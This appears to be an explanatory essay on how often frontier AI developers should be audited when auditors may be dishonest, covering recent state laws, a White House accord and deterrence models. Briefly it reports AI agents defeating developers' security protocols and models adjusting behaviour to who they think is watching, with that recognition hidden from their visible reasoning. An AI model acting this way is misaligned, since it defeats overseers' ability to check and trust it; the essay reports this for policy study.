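# How often to audit frontier AI developers when the auditors may not be trustworthy

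## Who audits frontier AI developers, how often, and who pays

In a frontier AI audit, an outside organisation checks whether a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI systems keeps its safety and security commitments, such as a promise to test each new model for its usefulness to weapon-makers before release, or to guard the model against theft. The *developer* is the company under audit, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The *auditor* is the independent organisation that checks the developer's claims, using access to non-public information. The *regulator* is the public body that sets the audit rules and penalises violations, and it may also check the auditors. The practice is new, and the first American state law to require such audits dates from July 2026, with none due under it before 2028.

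Audits differ from model evaluations, though press reports and bills often fail to distinguish them. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, classes both as third-party assessment. In a model evaluation, testers give an AI system tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network or answering questions about dangerous pathogens, and record what it can do and how it behaves. An audit examines the company. An auditor may read evaluation results and rerun some of the tests, but will also want to know who can copy the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), whether staff reported incidents as they should have, and whether managers released a model that the company's own rules would have held back. A California statute of September 2026 similarly defines a covered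 AI audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that compliance with state law requires.

An evaluation result applies only to the model tested, so the obvious time to repeat the evaluation is when a new model arrives. An audit examines the developer's conduct, which can change the week after the auditor leaves. How soon the auditor should return therefore depends on the developer's incentives rather than on the technology. They include what the developer would gain from a violation, what it would lose if someone exposed it, and how likely exposure is.

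### How auditors fail, and how audits fall in time

An audit exposes a violation only if the auditor finds it and then reports it. The *detection probability* is the chance that one honest audit finds an existing violation. *Auditor integrity* is the probability that an auditor who finds a violation reports it. Suppose, for illustration, that the detection probability is 0.5 and integrity is 0.8. One audit then exposes an existing violation with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If integrity falls to 0.4, that probability falls to 0.2, even though the number of visits, invoices and published reports stays the same.

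Bribery is the most obvious way for an auditor's integrity to fail. The developer learns what the auditor has found and gives them money or a favour to keep quiet. None of the critics cited below accuses anyone in frontier AI of this, and their complaints concern subtler failures.

An auditor that depends on a developer's fees may soften a finding even if nobody offers a bribe, because both sides know the developer will decide next year whether to renew the contract.

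Familiarity with the client's staff biases auditors even without a financial incentive. Auditors who spend months beside the people they are checking come to like them, trust their explanations and share their sense of what counts as a serious problem.

*Auditor capacity* is the ability to carry out audits and find violations, which is separate from the willingness to report them. An honest auditor with too few engineers misses violations or cannot make the visit at all. In the arithmetic above, a shortage of capacity lowers the detection probability or the number of audits, while bribes, fees and friendships lower integrity. The distinction is less clear when an auditor chooses not to look very hard to avoid finding anything awkward to report. A regulator cannot tell from a clean report alone whether the developer behaved well, the auditor missed a violation or the auditor kept quiet about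 one.

The *audit rate* is the expected number of audits per period. Audits at the same rate can be timed in very different ways. On a *fixed schedule*, the developer knows the audit dates in advance. On a *random schedule*, the dates are chosen at random, so the developer knows the rate but not the dates. An *event-triggered audit* starts when a defined event occurs, such as a serious incident or a large gain in capability. In continuous auditing, usually called *embedded assessment*, evaluators work inside the developer instead of visiting, with access like an employee's, either for a set period or indefinitely.

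### Illinois: an audit every year

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Skadden, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to place safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require an independent audit of compliance. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement on 1 January 2028.

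The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of "large frontier developers". These companies have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and, counting affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the preceding year. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later, the developer must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of its compliance. Since compliance includes following its own framework, the developer writes a good part of the standard that the auditor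 applies.

One audit a year is an audit rate of one if the period is a year. The act sets no date and lets the developer hire the auditor, so the two can agree on the timing. For deterrence, this is a fixed schedule, and it is convenient for the developer, who helps set it.

Other duties in the act have shorter timelines. A developer must publish a transparency report before or with each new frontier model, send the state a summary of risks from internal use of its models every three months (or on another reasonable schedule), and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. None of these events triggers an audit, so a developer that reports a critical safety incident in February may not be audited until the autumn.

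The act's independence rules are more detailed about money than about anything else. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The auditor's report must list the people who took part, their conflicts of interest and the method, and the lead auditor must sign it. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general.

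The act assigns nobody to check auditors, and no state body chooses, licenses or rechecks them (a *recheck* is a second, independent audit of the same thing, done to test the first auditor). The act sets penalties only for developers, so an auditor who leaves a finding out of the report faces none under it. A developer that skips its audit or breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation, which only the attorney general can pursue. For the smallest company the act covers, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue. The ban on result-dependent pay rules out the crudest way of buying a clean report, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

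### California: rules for auditors, and no duty to hire one

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws concerning the people who would do the verifying.

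SB 813 creates a class of auditors called independent verification organizations. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating these auditors and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds for suspension that the agency must consider include material misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest that impair independence, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an organisation's integrity. An auditor who hides a finding may therefore lose its designation, a penalty that Illinois lacks. But somebody has to discover the hidden finding first, and the statute provides for no rechecks.

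The text also states explicitly that no developer has to engage such an organisation or undergo an audit to operate in the state. Instead, it offers an inducement. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer that buys an audit as protection in court has a reason to want a clean one. The auditor may charge the developer it assesses reasonable market rates, again on condition that the fee does not depend on the result.

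AB 1405 adds compulsory registration. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered AI audits. An auditor may not seek or accept a job with the audited company while working on the audit, nor conduct an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would impair its objectivity. The public can report misconduct, and violators can be removed from the registry and referred to the attorney general. A law-firm summary on Mondaq adds that auditors may not assess their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company in the preceding 12 months. These rules address fees and familiarity more directly than anything in the Illinois act.

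Newsom then shortened the timetable with State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September. Its recitals cite as background AI agents that had defeated their developers' security protocols. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives the new deadlines as 1 May 2027 for the designation criteria and 1 December 2027 for key work on the registry. (Mondaq's summary has the December date in its list of deadlines and 1 May in its main text.) In the order, Newsom also asked for advice by 16 November on whether the law should place designated organisations on site at frontier developers to conduct periodic audits.

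The governor's office announced the advice on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the recommendations would have the state write baseline safety standards and require companies to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. If the legislature agreed, California would move from no required audits to something close to continuous ones. For now, the law lets each developer decide how often to be audited.

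Virginia is at an earlier stage than Illinois and California. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend a bill, but it does not require audits. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 account by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, includes Virginia because of HB 797. The group expects legislators to consider the recommended bill in early 2027.

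### Washington and Brussels

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require audits of large developers nationwide. An independent organisation would determine whether a developer's safety protocols keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports this provision without endorsing the whole bill. The bill has not become law. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote on it in September 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The bill also matters in Illinois, where a developer may satisfy the state act by complying with a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, if that law contains an audit requirement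 at least as demanding in substance.

The arrangement with the nearest deadline is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and praised the companies for policing themselves.

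The accord had no dates until 3 December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met the administration's AI task force. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House statement, which says each company is to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027. The word "monitor" may suggest an ongoing role, but the companies have no schedule for repeating audits. Stan (2026) also points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

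The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary and ties outside scrutiny to individual models rather than a fixed schedule. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that may pose systemic risk, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. These are model evaluations more than audits in the sense used here, and the second exception provides for a possible shortage of evaluators.

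### The evaluators' position

In Illinois, in California and under the accord, developers may choose and pay their own auditors. Outside evaluation of AI models already works this way. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess, which can create a conflict of interest. She said evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

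The remark is second-hand, a legislator's report of private conversations, and it does not show that any particular evaluator suppressed a finding. But it describes the mechanism exactly, and it adds the evaluator's fear of losing access to the usual account, which is about losing fees. A financial auditor who loses one client can approach hundreds of others, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an evaluator whom one of them shuts out loses a large share of the available work.

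Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compares developers paying their auditors directly to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She would prefer auditors to be paid from a common pool of money, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. The comparison fits Illinois fairly well, because developers there choose an auditor afresh each year. But bond issuers could play a few large agencies off against each other, while AI developers face a shortage of qualified auditors, which ought to give a good auditor some bargaining power. It is uncertain whether it does when the developer also controls the auditor's access.

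In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging developers to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest. The signatories also asked developers to give each of several evaluation groups the same level of access as the company's own safety staff.

The sharpest criticism concerns auditors' familiarity with the companies they audit, because the most ambitious proposals would increase it. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko put the idea to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo expects auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks to find it hard to criticise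 people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the idea "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

Yet Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people above all. He says an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. If he is right on both counts, close contact with people raises the detection probability but reduces auditors' integrity, so any access rule that improves one worsens the other.

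An honest auditor's findings can also be redacted. Amodei's proposal would let evaluators publish, but Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material. It could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects redactions to be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one. The Illinois act has the same weakness, since the copy the developer must send to the state is redacted.

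The least disputed complaint is that auditors lack capacity. Krywko reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit entails. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because auditors can't audit a role they don't understand, and that people with this expertise are hard to find. Even an honest auditor can report only the behaviour that tests bring out. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, and that their answers tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but newer models' visible reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person, which makes the adjustment harder to spot.

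People disagree about whether requiring audits by law would help. Bauer-Kahan fears that companies will test their models only to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that organisations assessed because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, and that assessors then struggle to win support for deeper changes. Both could be right, because a mandate like that of Illinois guarantees a yearly audit but has much less influence on how thorough the auditor is or which findings reach the report.

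The Illinois legislature chose one audit a year without giving a reason in the act. The White House accord does not specify a frequency. The right rate is unclear if some auditors will not always report what they find. More frequent audits might make up for their silence, or might only produce more clean reports and more fees.

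## The audit rate needed to deter violations when the auditor may be dishonest

More frequent audits can sometimes, but not always, make up for an auditor who doesn't report what they find. To tell when they can, it helps to first work out how often an auditor who reports everything would need to audit to deter violations.

### The threshold with an honest auditor

The calculation comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. A government can then reduce offences by raising either the probability of conviction or the punishment. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts generally think the probability matters more. In the simplest version of the model, offenders care only about average gains and losses,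 so deterrence depends only on the probability of conviction multiplied by the punishment.

For a frontier AI developer, the gain from a violation might be the revenue from releasing a model two months before its own safety framework would allow. The penalty is everything the developer loses if someone exposes the violation, including fines, customers and legal costs. The *deterrence threshold* is the lowest audit rate at which violating no longer pays, which is the lowest rate that satisfies

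audit rate × detection probability × penalty ≥ gain.

Suppose the gain from violating is 20 per period, the penalty is 100, and an audit detects a violation with probability 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any company. The expected penalty per audit is 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the audit rate must be at least 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4 to deter violations, or two audits every five periods.

At an audit rate of exactly 0.4, the developer is indifferent between violating and complying, so a regulator would want to audit slightly more often than that. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives a numerical example of a similar threshold, for a public body that announces in advance how often it will check claims for payments. A person entitled to 1 can claim 2 and faces a penalty of 4 if an audit exposes the lie. At an audit probability of one quarter, lying and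 honesty pay the same. The paper assumes that indifferent claimants do whatever is worst for the public body, whose payoff at that point is 0.25. Just above one quarter, everyone tells the truth and the payoff jumps to almost 1.9. A regulator of AI developers likewise loses much more by auditing slightly too little than by auditing slightly too much. Auditing at 0.45 takes an eighth more audits than necessary, while auditing at 0.38 saves a twentieth of them but loses all the deterrence.

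This reasoning assumes that the regulator has committed to audit at the stated rate even when violations seem rare. According to *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024), a monitor that can commit should either monitor just above the threshold rate, which deters every infraction, or never monitor, whichever is cheaper. Auditing at half the threshold rate costs half as much but deters nobody, at least if all developers would gain the same amount from a violation. A regulator that had not committed would be tempted to stop auditing once violations stopped, although Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) argue that its wish to collect data can partly replace a binding promise.

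One audit also covers many commitments. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in their encyclopedia survey *Law, Public Enforcement of*, call enforcement "general" when the same activity can reveal several kinds of violation, as when a police officer at the roadside may notice speeding or littering. Each violation then has its own threshold, and the audit rate must meet the highest one, which may not belong to the gravest violation. If failing to report an incident gains the developer only 5, but carries a penalty of 20 and a detection probability of 0.3, its threshold is 5 ÷ (20 × 0.3) = 0.83, about twice that of the larger violation above.

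### Correcting for integrity

Now let the auditor sometimes find a violation and keep quiet. If that silence costs the developer nothing, integrity simply enters the formula as another factor:

audit rate × detection probability × integrity × penalty ≥ gain.

At integrity 0.8, a violator's average penalty per audit is 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40, and the audit rate needed to deter the violation rises from 0.4 to 0.5 per period. At integrity 0.3, the average penalty is 15 and the required rate is 1.33 audits per period. If the period is a year, an annual audit of the kind Illinois requires would no longer deter this violation.

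The threshold varies inversely with the auditor's integrity, so the same loss of integrity raises it more when integrity is already low. A fall in integrity from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.57, while a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 raises it from 1.33 to 2. This makes the audit rate harder to set for a poor auditor, because the regulator can't observe integrity directly and a small error in estimating it changes the required rate more than the same error would for a good auditor.

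When the required rate exceeds one audit per period, the formula also slightly understates it, because it counts a full penalty each time an audit exposes the same violation. If the developer is penalized only once, then at integrity 0.3 the regulator would need one certain audit and a second with probability 0.39, a rate of 1.39 instead of 1.33. The correction is small here, but it assumes that the second auditor's honesty is independent of the first's.

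### When the developer pays for silence

The threshold of 1.33 is too high if the developer has to buy the auditor's silence, because it was calculated on the assumption that a corrupt audit deters nothing. Suppose a dishonest auditor who finds a violation takes a bribe of 30. At integrity 0.3, a violation that the auditor finds costs the developer 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 30 = 51 on average. The auditor finds half of them, so the expected cost per audit is 25.5. The threshold falls to 20 ÷ 25.5, or about 0.78, which means one audit per period is enough again.

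| Auditor integrity | Threshold if silence is free | Threshold if silence costs a bribe of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 4.00 | 1.08 |
| 0 | none | 1.33 |

An auditor who always takes the bribe deters violations as much as one who reports three in ten findings and hides the rest without being paid, because in both cases an audit costs the violator 15 on average.

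Deterrence therefore depends partly on why the auditor stays silent. Critics of frontier AI auditing worry about silence from causes such as an evaluator's fear of losing access. The developer pays nothing extra for this silence, since it would have renewed the contract anyway. Bribery is the more serious crime, but for a given level of integrity, unpaid silence weakens deterrence more. The middle column of the table is probably the better guide to frontier AI.

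The classic treatment of bribes as partial deterrents is Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*. An enforcement agent who has caught an offender can save the offender the whole fine by keeping quiet. Any bribe greater than zero and smaller than the fine leaves both of them better off, so they strike a deal, and the size of the bribe depends on their bargaining power:

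bribe = enforcer's bargaining share × fine.

In the formula, a bribe of 30 on a penalty of 100 corresponds to a bargaining share of 0.3. A higher penalty raises the bribe because the developer has more to gain by avoiding the penalty. If the penalty doubles to 200, the same auditor can get 60. The higher penalty and larger bribe make violating more expensive. At integrity 0.3, the expected cost per audit doubles to 51, and the threshold drops from 0.78 to 0.39.

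The model assumes that every auditor is corruptible, so a larger bribe cannot corrupt anyone new. In practice, an auditor who would refuse a bribe of 30 might accept 60, so a higher penalty could lower integrity by raising the bribes developers offer. If an auditor's integrity starts at 0.8 and bribes stay at 30 per cent of the penalty, doubling the penalty still improves deterrence unless integrity falls to about 0.19 or lower. If developers can get silence without paying, a fall to 0.4 is enough to cancel the improvement.

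The auditor's bargaining share is hard to guess for frontier AI. A developer that chooses its own auditor has more bargaining power, which lowers the auditor's share. A share of 0.1 instead of 0.3 would raise the threshold at integrity 0.3 from 0.78 to 1.08. The shortage of qualified auditors raises their share and so lowers the threshold.

Polinsky and Shavell also consider why a mutually profitable bribe might fail. An inspector who has taken the money can still threaten to report the violation, and an offender who expects this won't pay. They can avoid this problem if the inspector gathers no evidence or hands it to the offender. There are good security reasons for the limits on note-taking and copying that Illinois allows, but they would also make it easier for a corrupt auditor to promise credibly that no record will surface later.

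### Extortion and false findings

So far the only dishonest act considered has been failing to report a violation. An enforcer can also demand money from an innocent person by threatening to report them (extortion), or actually make the false report (framing). Polinsky and Shavell show that both weaken deterrence, because someone who expects to pay even when innocent has less to lose by offending.

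Their numerical example separates the two effects. The fine is $10,000 and the probability of detection is 0.11, so without corruption an offence pays only for people who gain more than 0.11 × $10,000 = $1,100 from it. If enforcers have a bargaining share of 0.7, an offender who is caught pays a bribe of $7,000 instead of the fine, which lowers the expected cost of offending to $770. Innocent people also face a 0.033 probability that enforcers will threaten them and collect the same $7,000, so obeying the law costs $231 on average. Offending then costs only $770 − $231 = $539 more than obeying the law, so corruption cuts deterrence by more than half.

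Honest mistakes have the same effect as framing, as Polinsky and Shavell's later survey explains. Suppose auditors of integrity 0.8 also wrongly report a compliant developer in one audit out of ten. Compliance now costs an average of 10 per audit, so violating adds only 40 − 10 = 30. The audit rate needed to deter violations rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Replacing an auditor who reports too few violations with one who reports every doubtful case therefore doesn't solve the problem. This matters for AI audits because they have no agreed standard of rigour, and much of a finding may rest on judgement, such as whether a developer's tests were thorough enough.

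Rewarding enforcers for reporting violations discourages bribery, because they lose the reward if they take the bribe, but it also encourages false reports. In the 2001 example, after Polinsky and Shavell add some checking for bribery and framing, a reward above $638 would make framing profitable, while stopping bribery would take a reward of $8,000. The best policy is to pay $638 and tolerate bribery. Together with the risk of punishment for bribery and slightly more detection, this raises the critical gain (the gain above which an offence pays) from $539 to $935. With weaker enforcers and fewer chances to frame people, the best reward is $9,600, which eliminates bribery but not extortion.

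Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the state should punish bribery and framing as heavily as it can but should not punish extortion. They argue that an enforcer deterred from extorting money from innocent people will frame them instead, which is worse for them. They concede that this may not hold if framing takes effort, or if innocent people can't tell whether a threat to frame them is serious. Both conditions seem likely in an audit of a large AI developer, so the advice against punishing extortion probably does not apply there. An auditor would have to build a false case out of the developer's own records, and the developer's lawyers would have to guess whether the auditor meant to publish it.

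### How penalties can backfire

The calculations above hold the detection probability at 0.5 whatever happens to the auditor. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, drop that assumption for an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution. The inspector decides how hard to look while the factory decides how much to pollute, and if the inspector finds unreported pollution, the two negotiate a bribe.

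According to Bardhan (1997), a survey of the economics of corruption, a small increase in the penalty for taking bribes does not end bribery. The inspector asks for a larger bribe to cover the greater risk. But finding pollution becomes less profitable for the inspector, who puts less effort into looking, so the factory is less likely to pay anything and may pollute more. A small increase in the reward for reporting pollution also raises the bribe, but it has the opposite effect, because the inspector gains more from a discovery and looks harder. Bribery ends only when the reward or the penalty rises enough that the bribe the inspector demands exceeds what the factory will pay.

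The same thing could happen with a dishonest auditor of AI developers. With integrity at 0.3 and a bribe of 30, the threshold is 0.78. Suppose a new penalty on corrupt auditors raises the bribe to 40 but makes them look less carefully, so that the detection probability drops from 0.5 to 0.3. The higher bribe does not make up for the lower detection probability, so the expected cost per audit falls from 25.5 to 17.4 and the threshold rises to 1.15.

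Mookherjee and Png conclude that society should eliminate corruption, since bribes are an inefficient way to motivate inspectors. Polinsky and Shavell would tolerate some corruption. They attribute the difference to fines, which have no upper limit in Mookherjee and Png's model but cannot exceed a person's wealth in their own. Polinsky and Shavell's conclusion seems more applicable to frontier AI, where statutes cap the fines.

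An auditor may keep quiet about violations without being bribed. *Firm corruption in the presence of an auditor* (Dietrich, McHardy and Sharma, 2010) models an auditor that also sells consultancy services to the firm it audits. The firm spends a constant share of its profit on these services, and the auditor always sees the firm's corruption. If the auditor reports it, the firm pays a penalty, which reduces its profit and therefore the auditor's fees. If the auditor keeps quiet, the authorities may still find out and penalise both.

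Suppose the consultancy share is 10 per cent, the firm's penalty is 100 and the chance of outside discovery is 0.2. Silence saves the auditor 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8 in fees. If the auditor's own penalty is 30 and hiding the corruption costs 1, silence costs 0.2 × 30 + 1 = 7, so the auditor keeps quiet. With a firm penalty of 80, silence would save only 6.4, so the auditor would report and the firm would lose the full 80. Raising the penalty from 80 to 100 therefore stops the auditor from reporting and reduces the firm's expected loss from 80 to 0.2 × 100 = 20.

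Das and colleagues, by contrast, prove that higher penalties can only help in their setting, where audits always reveal a lie and nobody has a reason to hide the result. The auditor in Dietrich and colleagues' model does have a reason to hide it. A ban on result-dependent fees, like the one in Illinois, would not obviously remove that reason, because the fees depend on the client's profit rather than on the auditor's report. Raising the auditor's expected loss along with the developer's penalty would prevent the reversal, as would making the auditor's income independent of the developer's.

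### Sending the same auditor back

An integrity of 0.8 can mean that every auditor reports four findings in five, with the outcome of each audit independent of the others, or that four auditors in five report every finding and the fifth reports none. The difference doesn't matter for a single audit, but it does when the regulator audits more often to compensate for dishonesty.

Suppose a violation continues through four audits, an auditor is honest with probability 0.8, and an honest auditor has a 0.5 chance of detecting the violation in each audit. If integrity is a lasting trait and the same auditor returns every time, the violation is exposed only if the auditor is honest and detects it at least once, which has probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.5⁴) = 0.75. If integrity is drawn independently for each audit, each audit has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 chance of exposing the violation, and the probability that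 at least one does is 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87.

| Audits of the same violation | Same auditor, integrity 0.8 | Fresh draw, integrity 0.8 | Same auditor, integrity 0.3 | Fresh draw, integrity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Limit | 0.80 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |

Repeated visits by the same auditor can make up for weak detection, since an honest auditor eventually finds the violation, but the probability of exposure never exceeds the auditor's integrity. Suppose the violator pays nothing for a dishonest auditor's silence and is penalized only once per violation. At integrity 0.3, the threshold is then about 1.67 audits per period with a returning auditor, against 1.39 when a new auditor is drawn for each audit. Below integrity 0.2, no number of audits by a returning auditor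 is enough, because the expected penalty stays below 0.2 × 100 = 20, the gain from the violation. With a new auditor each time, three audits per period are still enough at integrity 0.15.

If dishonesty is a lasting trait, the developer can also learn whether its auditor has it. A developer that has been violating its commitments and receives a clean report knows, unlike the regulator, that the auditor either missed the violation or hid it. Starting from integrity 0.8, one such report raises the probability that the auditor is dishonest from 0.2 to 0.33, and four raise it to 0.8. The developer's expected penalty from the fifth audit is then only 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10, and the audit rate needed to deter it has risen from 0.5 to 2. Offering a bribe is a faster way to learn, because the developer finds out in the first negotiation whether the auditor is dishonest.

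Real auditors fall somewhere between these cases. An audit firm depends on a client for years, while the members of its team change. A team that uses the same tests every year will also tend to miss the same things, and then the figures are too high even for an honest returning auditor. Changing auditors brings the odds closer to those for fresh draws, but only if the auditors' weaknesses are unrelated. If every auditor depends on the same few developers for access, a new one may keep quiet for the same reason as the old one.

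Sending several auditors at once raises a similar doubt. Bardhan reports that the political economist Susan Rose-Ackerman suggests giving officials overlapping responsibilities to make bribery harder, because the briber must then persuade all of them. He also mentions that Singapore had its customs agents work in pairs, but adds that teams sometimes collude to demand larger bribes.

### Violations that no realistic audit rate deters

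Frequent audits can make up for a low penalty only up to a point. If the developer pays once per violation and the penalty is smaller than the gain, violating is profitable even when exposure is certain. Illinois caps the penalty for a repeat violation at $3 million. With one audit a year, a detection probability of 0.5 and auditor integrity of 0.8, the expected fine is 0.4 × $3 million = $1.2 million, which is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company the act covers. Deterrence in Illinois must therefore come mainly from the other consequences of exposure, such as lost customers or lawsuits, and these depend on the finding not being redacted.

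Polinsky and Shavell point out that a state can offset bribery by raising fines, but only if fines are not already as high as offenders can pay. A frontier developer could pay far more than $3 million, so the Illinois legislature could raise its cap. A low, flat cap also weakens what Polinsky and Shavell's survey calls marginal deterrence. If small and large violations carry the same fine, a developer that has decided to break the rules has no reason to choose the small one.

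The ideal fine for a catastrophe may also be too large for a company to pay. The survey's formula for that fine is the harm divided by the probability of detection. If audits expose violations with probability 0.4, a disaster that does $100 billion of damage would call for a fine of $250 billion, which few companies could pay. Fining the dangerous act instead of the disaster makes the fine more manageable. In the survey's example, the state can fine a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank before the tank leaks. If a violation adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of the $100 billion disaster, the expected harm is $100 million and the matching fine is $250 million. Audits make such fines possible because they can find the violation before it causes harm. But someone has to estimate the one-in-a-thousand chance, and the difficulty of calculating expected harm is a reason given in the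 survey for preferring fines for actual harm.

In the standard economic model of crime, the best policy also leaves some offenders undeterred, because those at the margin gain about as much as the harm they cause and catching them costs money. That argument fails when a developer that gains 20 could do damage thousands of times as large. A regulator would then want an audit rate high enough to deter the developer with the most to gain, but it does not know how large that gain is. If the gain is 50, the threshold audit rate at integrity 0.8 is 1.25, two and a half times the threshold for a gain of 20.

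The formula also assumes that a developer stops once an auditor has caught it. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) analyse a firm that can instead pay to redesign the violation, so that the regulator has to detect it again. When penalties are capped, they find that the firm either complies from the start, does harm until the regulator recognises the violation and then stops, or keeps redesigning indefinitely.

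A much simpler calculation with the numbers used above gives the same three outcomes. Suppose integrity is 0.8 and silence is free, so that each audit has a 0.4 chance of exposing the violation. The developer earns 20 per period until it is exposed and pays a penalty of 100. It can then spend 25 to redesign the violation so that it is disguised, and earn 20 per period again until the next exposure. At an audit rate of 0.5, exposure takes five periods on average, so the developer would earn 100 and then lose 100, and has no reason to start. At 0.45, it earns about 111 before exposure, which covers the penalty but not the redesign, so it violates until caught and then stops. At 0.3, it earns about 167, which covers both, so it continues violating after it is caught.

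In this last range, extra audits do not reduce violations. Raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.3 increases exposures from 8 to 12 per hundred periods, but the developer is in violation during all hundred at either rate. The regulator collects more fines and handles more cases while the harm continues, which Jin and colleagues call congestion. In their model, monitoring reduces harm only when the regulator invests enough to make redesign unprofitable. If the firm can use AI to redesign more cheaply, the regulator must invest more. In the simple version, the audit rate needed to stop the cycle rises from 0.4 to 0.48 when the redesign cost falls from 25 to 5.

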